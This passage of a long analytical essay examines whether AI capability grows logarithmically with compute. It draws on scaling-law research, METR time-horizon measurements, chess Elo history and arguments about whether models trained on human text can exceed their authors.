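If a measure improved logarithmically with scale, both steps down its column would be the same size. Total loss falls by 0.088 and then by 0.038, which is worse than logarithmic. Ord's measure of accuracy, 1 / total loss, also improves more slowly than logarithmically, and it cannot exceed 0.55, the score of a perfect predictor. The reciprocal of the reducible loss more than doubles at each step, which is better than logarithmic. Only the last column, the number of times the reducible loss has halved, grows logarithmically.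 Altman's sentence about intelligence and the log of resources is therefore true of pretraining if intelligence means that number, and false if it means any of the other three measures.

One could also look at the probabilities themselves. A fall of 0.088 in the loss means that the model gives the true next token about 9% more probability, on a geometric average. These gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model gives the exact text of a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^38 times higher. Nothing in the mathematics of loss makes either this number or Ord's the better measure of ability.

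### Why would loss follow a power law?

One explanation is that language requires a huge number of separate skills, some far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model learns these skills in order, from the most often needed to the least. Suppose the frequency of the nth most common skill is proportional to 1/n^(1+α), and the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N. The skills it lacks then add a loss proportional to 1/N^α, which is a power law. Each doubling of the model adds twice as many skills as the previous one, but they are needed less often, so each reduces the loss by less.

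Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. They also automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies fall at about the rate the theory requires.

The theory also connects the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula. A model has to come across a rare skill often enough to learn it, and in the simplest version this makes the data exponent equal to α/(1 + α), where α is the parameter exponent. The corrected value, α = 0.35, gives a predicted data exponent of 0.26. The fitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the simplest version fails. *Physics of Skill Learning*, a 2025 paper on models of this kind, suggests a reason, noting that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under the most basic training method. It describes a variant, the Domino model, in which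 the exponents for model size and training steps are equal, and this looks closer to published results.

The other leading explanation is geometric. It treats every possible passage as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each independent way passages vary. A network approximates the right prediction across this space in small patches. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many, so progress is slow when d is large. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predict an exponent of about 4/d. The prediction held on artificial tasks whose dimension they could set and measure independently.

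For real language, d is hard to estimate. The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies 11 or 12. Much of that gap probably comes from whether the formula includes a floor, rather than from the geometry of text. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) found that merging the categories a network had to tell apart didn't change the data exponent, which is some indirect evidence that the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the particular task.

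Both theories describe a long tail of ever weaker patterns. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) likewise describes data whose power-law structure has no natural cutoff, so a larger model always has more to learn. Both theories also attribute the exponent mainly to the data. If the data alone set the exponent, a better network design could lower the curve of reducible loss but couldn't make it steeper.

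### Do better algorithms change the slope?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord assumed that a year of algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by about three without changing the shape of the curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption, starting from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

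The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. They then trained models of many sizes to compare their scaling slopes. A modern transformer and one without most of the post-2017 improvements had nearly identical slopes, as Ord would expect.

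But the transformer had a steeper slope than the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, the researchers estimated the gap at about 77 times. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also helped more at larger scales. By their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

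The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models rest on a long extrapolation, though their direction may still be right. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed multiplier of two to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit grows with compute. One estimates a benefit of 7 times at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20 times at only 10^20. These estimates can't both be right, but both studies contradict a fixed multiplier.

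Ord was right about most improvements but wrong about the most important one. That improvement changed the slope, though the result was still a very gentle power law. Forecasters therefore can't use a single multiplier to convert an algorithmic improvement into effective compute. The same algorithm can be worth 8 times the compute in a small experiment and 77 times in a larger one.

### The supply of text

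If parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 292 trillion. The amount of text people write does not increase just because developers have more compute.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of data limits how much enlarging a model can reduce its loss. If a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and kept enlarging the model, the parameter term would shrink towards zero, but the data term would stay at 0.075 with the corrected constants. Almost half of Chinchilla's reducible loss would remain, however much compute the developer used.

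The formula assumes that a model sees each passage about once, but developers can train on the same text repeatedly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law that covers up to 64 passes. A version based on models with 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. That error is reasonable for such a wide range of conditions, but it is larger than the 4% to 6% drop in total loss from a hundredfold increase in compute in the worked example above. The law is therefore too coarse to forecast the loss of a particular frontier model.

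Better text can make up for some of the shortage too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They judged the models by scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different datasets.

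It is doubtful that the factor of 12 applies to frontier models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, and Chinchilla took more than 50,000 times as many. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which the Forethought notes also cite, found that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as scale increases. With enough compute, filtering nothing worked best.

### Do the curves still hold at the frontier?

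Developers use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how reliable these predictions are. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published series of training runs, then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

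Some of that spread came from fitting programs that hadn't found the best solution, but better fitting didn't eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. When the curve is this flat, small differences in loss correspond to huge differences in compute, so a curve can predict loss quite accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting the compute needed to reach a given loss.

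Long extrapolations do sometimes succeed. One of the four series came from Will Held and the Marin Community, whose 2026 report, cited in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, is titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. The two results are compatible, since one of many equally good curves may turn out to be right. A different formula may also help, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), which combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. In one test with a limited selection of training runs, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but with the full set of runs the two errors were nearly equal.

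The best public evidence on the largest models is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports the losses, which it calls log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Code is more predictable than prose, so the losses are far lower than Chinchilla's 1.9.

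Loss fell unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the steep drop in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, because the test set is small, according to OpenAI, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens during this period.

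Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still works. They are convincing on that point, but they can't show whether the old power law still holds, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than compute. The irreducible loss on this code is also unknown. The step from GPT-4 to an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 removed a quarter of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.3, but almost half if it is 0.6.

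Much of the recent progress in language models would not show up in even a perfect curve of pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability while GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

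## Is the gain in ability really logarithmic, or does that depend on how ability is measured?

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what people want from a model, such as the ability to fix a bug or finish a proof. On tests of such work, ability seems to grow roughly with the logarithm of compute when measured in log-odds, the unit behind many modern IQ tests, which means that the odds of success grow roughly as a power of compute. The length of the tasks that models can finish, meanwhile, has been growing exponentially. Whether returns look poor or excellent depends mostly on which of these measures one plots.

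### The case for the logarithm

The LessWrong essay that estimated a tenfold increase in effective compute to be worth about 50 IQ points makes the best case for logarithmic returns. It starts from the observation that models usually fail most of a new AI test at first, then improve quickly, then slow down because few questions remain. Scores on a typical test take six months to two years to go from 10% to 90%. That rise usually takes roughly 3 to 100 times as much effective compute, and the scores form a symmetrical S when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute.

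Psychologists use the same curve in item response theory, a statistical model of how people answer test questions. The probability p that someone answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

Here x is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. In the essay's version for AI, x is the logarithm of effective compute. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(x − d). The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p), and it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute.

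The figure of 50 IQ points comes from equating two ranges. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, and models' scores on a typical AI test rise from low to high over about one order of magnitude. The match is loose because the first range is for a single question and the second is for a whole test. A whole test mixes easy and hard questions, so scores rise over a wider range, and a fairer comparison would give more than 50 points.

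The closest thing to a direct measurement gives far fewer IQ points per order of magnitude of compute. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ questions that should not be in their training data. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that is also the gain per order of magnitude, and it is below even the essay's wide range of 25 to 100. The essay treats the result as a lower bound, because models are much better at some kinds of question than others, which slows the rise of the total score. That may be right, but such uneven ability also suggests that IQ is a poor scale for models.

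The S-curves could come from how tests are designed. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so scores on any test that models first fail and later pass must follow some kind of S-curve. Designers also avoid publishing tests that models have already solved, and they include hard questions so that a test stays useful for longer. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast models were improving.

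One reply is that the range of compute over which models go from failing a test to passing it is informative, even if the shape of the curve isn't. Suppose that success depended on compute itself rather than its logarithm, and that models went from failing one test to passing it as compute rose from 10 units to 20. For a later test of the same sharpness, the rise might be from 1,000 units to 1,010, an increase of 1%, which a developer would achieve almost at once. In practice, recent tests still take a severalfold increase. This is a fair point, but designers also partly choose the range, since they can add enough hard questions to make a test last a year.

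### Three curves from one set of scores

Suppose success on some task rises from 10% to 90% over exactly one order of magnitude, and the curve continues the same way.

| Effective compute | Success rate | Log-odds | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.2 | 0.11 |
| 3.2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 32 | 98.8% | 4.4 | 81 |
| 100 | 99.86% | 6.6 | 729 |

The success rate rises by 40 percentage points twice and then almost stops rising. The log-odds rise by 2.2 from each row to the next, so on that scale returns are exactly logarithmic. The odds themselves grow ninefold with each row, or 81-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. This is a power law with an exponent of about 1.9, so the odds grow almost with the square of compute.

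We can't tell from the scores which column measures intelligence, because stretching some parts of the ability scale and squeezing others would leave the models in the same order. Item response theory gets its equal steps by assuming that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along the same S-shaped curve for every question, apart from the curve's position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data show only which model is better, not by how much.

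One advantage of log-odds is that a step up in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, easy or hard, if all the questions separate stronger from weaker test-takers equally well. But a company that has to pay for each mistake will care more about the failure rate, which falls from 10% to 0.14% in the last three rows.

### Small errors and long tasks

Failure rates matter most when a task has many steps, as with the proof that needs 100 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step wrong independently with probability e, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 50% gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which is about 0.69/e when e is small. A model with a 1% error rate therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the same drop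 in error rate would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which most people would take to mean that progress had stopped.

If the success rates in the table are for single steps, increasing compute from 10 to 100 lengthens the task a model can complete from about 7 steps to about 500. But if errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by a factor of 1.5. The difference comes from the far end of the S-curve. Tests are least reliable there, because a few faulty questions or wrong answer keys can hide any improvement beyond 99%.

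Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

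Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, so a one-step test would have shown no benefit from size. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains didn't appear to shrink as the models got larger, though Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from any one model family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

Within 15 turns, even the best of these models got the total right less than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be almost 5% per turn to produce that result, but the first step was nearly perfect, so the error rate must have risen along the way. The researchers then inserted a controlled number of mistakes into the record of each model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the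 record had no mistakes, but adding mistakes still made them less accurate.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model many words at once and found the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. R1, the reasoning model built on it, passed 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every addition had the same chance of error, Claude would make about one mistake in 1,900 additions and GPT-5 about one in 10,000, so both would score over 99.9% on single additions.

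The formula explains why small improvements can matter a lot, but it is too simple for forecasting. Real tasks have steps of unequal difficulty, and a programmer or a model that notices a mistake can often fix it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

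In January, METR (2026) reported that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grown 3.6 times longer each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that growth has since sped up to a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check.

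The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but a bias that grows with task length would change the slope. Such a bias could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people,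 and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. It adds that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for tasks that the company's own researchers gave to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon was therefore roughly two hours, less than a tenth of METR's highest figure.

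Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly misrepresents both what models can do and how fast they are improving. He is right about what models can do, but the evidence on how fast they are improving is mixed. Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. But between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's had on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of this improvement may reflect a change in which tasks the researchers chose to hand over.

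Exponential growth in time horizons doesn't refute logarithmic returns, because hours may be the wrong unit for ability. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of ability, that one update would have added more ability than all previous progress in computing. Similarly, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers on some tasks from METR's codebase, but nobody would call them ten times as intelligent. The logarithm of the horizon is closer to what most people mean by ability. Hours are better for estimating how much paid work a model could take over.

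### Does compute explain the trend?

The LessWrong essay's estimate of growth in effective compute is also about tenfold a year. The two trends suggest that time horizons are growing in proportion to effective compute, so the logarithm of the horizon grows with the logarithm of compute. But they don't establish a general law that models with ten times the compute can do tasks ten times as long.

But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, whether or not one causes the other. The exponent, which is the slope of that line, has also changed. The same reasoning would have given about 0.56 when horizons grew 3.6-fold a year, and it gives 1 with tenfold growth. If effective compute grew at roughly the same rate in both periods, as the essay's estimate suggests, something other than the growth rate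 of compute changed. By the second period, developers had begun to train models heavily with reinforcement learning and to let them reason for longer.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. The company gave METR access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of test results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, but was very uncertain about that figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had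 found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It applies item response theory to about 50 tests and 200 models, treating each test as one long question. Each model's ability and each test's difficulty and sharpness are estimated together, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. The index can therefore compare models that were never given the same test, if other models and tests link them.

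Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each tenfold increase came with a gain of about 14 to 16 points, much as Altman's statement about the log of resources would predict.

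This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index uses the logistic formula, so a steady gain in log-odds automatically counts as steady progress. A graph of the models' rank order would look much the same, since the index correlates with rank at about 0.97.

The comparison is also circular, because a better method's contribution to effective compute is calculated from the improvement it brings. If a new training method raises a model's score by 14 points, and 14 points used to take ten times the compute, the method counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. The new model then falls on the old line however much the method raised its score. To test the line, researchers have to hold the method fixed and vary only the compute, as they do in scaling-law experiments.

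The index has not followed a single straight line over time either. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests. Newer tests tend to separate models more sharply than older ones, and many cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

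### Sixty years of computer chess

Chess offers a much longer record, and a scale that comes from winning and losing instead of from a designer's choice of questions. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Two equally rated players each expect to score 50% of the points, and a player rated 400 higher expects to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. These expected scores follow the same item response formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

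*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the computing power they used rose by a factor of about 100 million. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points.

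The table shows what this rate would mean for a program playing against a copy of itself that has less computing power.

| Computing power | Rating gain | Expected score against the original | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 242 | 80% | 4 |
| 100 | 484 | 94% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 98.5% | 65 |

Thompson and colleagues contrast their results with standard economic theory, which assumes that output follows a power law in its inputs. They conclude that computing power must grow exponentially to produce linear improvements. That is correct for Elo ratings, but the last column of the table follows a power law with an exponent of 0.6, which is the kind of relationship economists assume. The two descriptions differ only because Elo ratings are logarithms of odds.

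Chess also suggests why the gain might be logarithmic. A program looks ahead by examining possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. If each player had ten possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and each further move would take ten times as much computing power. If each further move adds about the same number of rating points, the rating grows with the logarithm of computing power. Many problems that require searching through combinations have this structure, but it isn't obvious that writing an essay or learning a language does.

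The figure of 242 points probably overstates the effect of computing power, because programmers were improving their methods over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points. That is not far below 242, so the logarithmic pattern in chess is probably real, even if the exact slope is uncertain.

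The same paper found that performance in three practical fields improved in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Ten times the computing power went with an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day weather forecasts, 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicting the shapes of proteins, and 43 percentage points in the oil company BP's rate of successful drilling. The drilling trend can't continue for long, because three such gains would take the success rate past 100%. Any measure with a maximum can rise in a straight line only over a limited range.

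Elo ratings have no upper limit, so the scale continues past the best human player. In 2021 the program Stockfish 13 was rated 3547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 2% of the points against Stockfish 13.

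## Can a model trained to predict human text outperform the people who wrote it?

Stockfish outplays every human because it searches ahead through possible moves, not because it imitates human games. A language model in pretraining learns almost entirely from what people wrote, so it is less obvious how it could surpass them. Yet chess models trained only on the games of weak players have outplayed every one of those players, mainly because the players agreed on good moves more often than they made the same mistakes. This limits how far such a model can surpass the players, since it also learns the mistakes they all make.

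### Does prediction produce an average?

The "average" argument describes training that minimises the square of the error. Suppose half the documents that mention a town give its population as 10,000 and the other half give it as 50,000. A program trained that way would answer 30,000, a figure that appears in no document. A language model's loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If we treat each figure as one token and the model gives the first a probability of q and the second 1 − q, its average loss is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is ½. The model learns that both figures are equally likely and that 30,000 is very unlikely. In general, loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of what comes next in each context.

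Context can change those frequencies enormously. Suppose experts write 1% of the text on some subject, and a passage contains a phrase that experts use 100 times as often as other people do. That phrase raises the odds that an expert wrote the passage from 1:99 to about even. A second such phrase, if independent of the first, raises them to about 100:1, and the prediction then depends almost entirely on the text experts wrote.

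A more careful version of the argument still holds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that training a statistical model to do well on average sacrifices performance in rare situations to improve it in common ones. They expect such models to struggle with anything novel, perhaps without giving any sign of it. If larger models learn rarer skills, as the theory of Michaud and colleagues predicts, they should handle rare situations better, but this reasoning doesn't extend to situations that appear nowhere in the data.

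### The best author as a ceiling

The claim that a model cannot surpass the best author it learned from is harder to dismiss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with rewards, says that a model that learns from expert examples "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator", because it copies the expert's path without learning why that path was good.

Copying stops improving a model once there is nothing better to copy, so further progress would need another mechanism, which might be slower. This version of the claim allows for superhuman AI, and it doesn't apply to skills that belong to the training process itself, such as finding patterns in huge amounts of text, because there the model isn't copying anyone. People often reply that there is nothing special about the human level, so a quickly improving machine should pass it without slowing down, but this assumes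 that whatever drives the improvement will keep working.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models to writing, libraries and markets, which pass on and reorganise what people already know. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. They write that imitation would have no point without innovation. People can act on the world, build new theories of it and revise them when the evidence changes. Farrell and colleagues think that large models lack these abilities and that scaling won't supply them.

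They also concede that models might find patterns in human text that no single person could see. This is a large concession, because if such a pattern were real and useful, it would be hard to distinguish from a new concept. The disagreement is then partly about whether finding something no author noticed counts as innovation, or whether innovation requires contact with the world outside the text.

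Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this idea by asking children, adults and language models to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, they had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is usually associated with a compass, but only the teapot would work. Adults chose the useful object 96% of the time, children aged three to seven 85%, and GPT-4 76%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, chose it only 9% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it must have often chosen objects like the ruler instead.

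Yiu and colleagues concluded that large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But that conclusion looks fragile given the jump from 9% to 76% between two models from one company, both of which are now very old. The task also only required choosing among three objects, which falls far short of inventing a tool.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that human ability does not set a ceiling for models trained on human text, because predicting text can be harder than producing it. One of his examples uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a longer text. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is meant to be practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The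 page's author already had the texts and only needed a program to compute the hashes. A model predicting the page is given each hash first, and could predict the text that follows only by working it out from the hash.

Ordinary writing has the same property. Researchers only had to observe the experimental results they report in a scientific paper, but a model predicting those results has to work them out in advance. People also spend hours revising a paragraph that the model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

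AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that bears more directly on abstraction. Doctors write case notes about a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model trained on such notes would have to form something like a theory of the disease, a concept that no human had.

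Yudkowsky is right that loss continues to fall as predictions improve, even after they become better than any person's. But an incentive to develop an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Some critics who commented on his post accepted his conclusion but objected to his comparison between the training task and the task of being human. One of his defenders agreed that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular system can achieve. For example, breaking the hashes in the list would lower the loss slightly, but ordinary training has no realistic way to teach a network to do it, so in practice that part of the loss is irreducible.

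The case notes are more promising, because a model could learn from them in stages. It could start by learning that "cough" and "fever" often occur together, which gives a rough prediction, and then gradually improve its predictions with better theories of the disease. Whether it reaches a good theory would depend on the number of notes and how regular the disease is.

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that a perfect predictor would need a large fraction of all human abilities, but pointed out that the abilities people care about might depend on the last small part of the reducible loss, which would take an impractical amount of compute to remove. The same post predicted that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and later models have proved that wrong. The argument about reducible loss is still logically sound, because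 a scaling law gives the total loss but not the abilities that come with it.

A model trained to imitate people can also fall well short of them. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model that adapts its style to written instructions, trained 14 copies of a base model rated 1886, each on the games of one player (ten current stars and four historical players). In new games, the rate at which the copies matched their players' moves changed by between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points, and their strength stayed within 40 rating points of the base model's. They picked up at most a little of their players' style and none of the strength that separates a grandmaster from a good amateur. Each copy had only about 1,000 to 10,000 games to learn from, and a record of moves leaves out the calculation behind them.

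### Why a good predictor may write badly

A model could be superhuman at prediction and still write ordinary text, since an accurate prediction of a mediocre writer's text is also mediocre. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same mistakes, though she is not necessarily as prone to them herself. nost described much of language modelling as working out which abilities a writer shouldn't reveal, and concluded that prompting tends to underestimate what a model can do.

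In chess, predicting human moves is a different skill from playing well. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes a program that learned to predict human players' moves. Maia predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time, while versions of Stockfish, a far stronger player, match human moves about 38% of the time. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

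Language models can also perform below their ability. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in tests of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. The answers became more accurate, and the language more complex, as the age of the child being played increased. The models evidently knew more than they showed when playing the youngest. The study doesn't show that models have hidden ability above the adult human level, though, because the ability it revealed was below that level.

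In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to get a model to outperform the people whose text it was trained on. He argued that to predict people well, a model has to learn what makes them behave as they do. One could then ask it what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, and it might extrapolate from real people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

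One difficulty is that ordinary people wrote the genius characters in the training text. When a novel introduces the greatest physicist in the world, the novelist writes what the physicist says next, so a good predictor should expect words the novelist would write. Sutskever's method works only if the model generalises beyond such examples. He discussed why people generalise better than models do when he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025.

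### Learning from weak chess players

Chess players have ratings, so researchers can exclude everyone above a chosen level from the training data and check whether the model plays above that level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transcendence*. They use the title word to mean that a model outperforms everyone whose output it was trained on.

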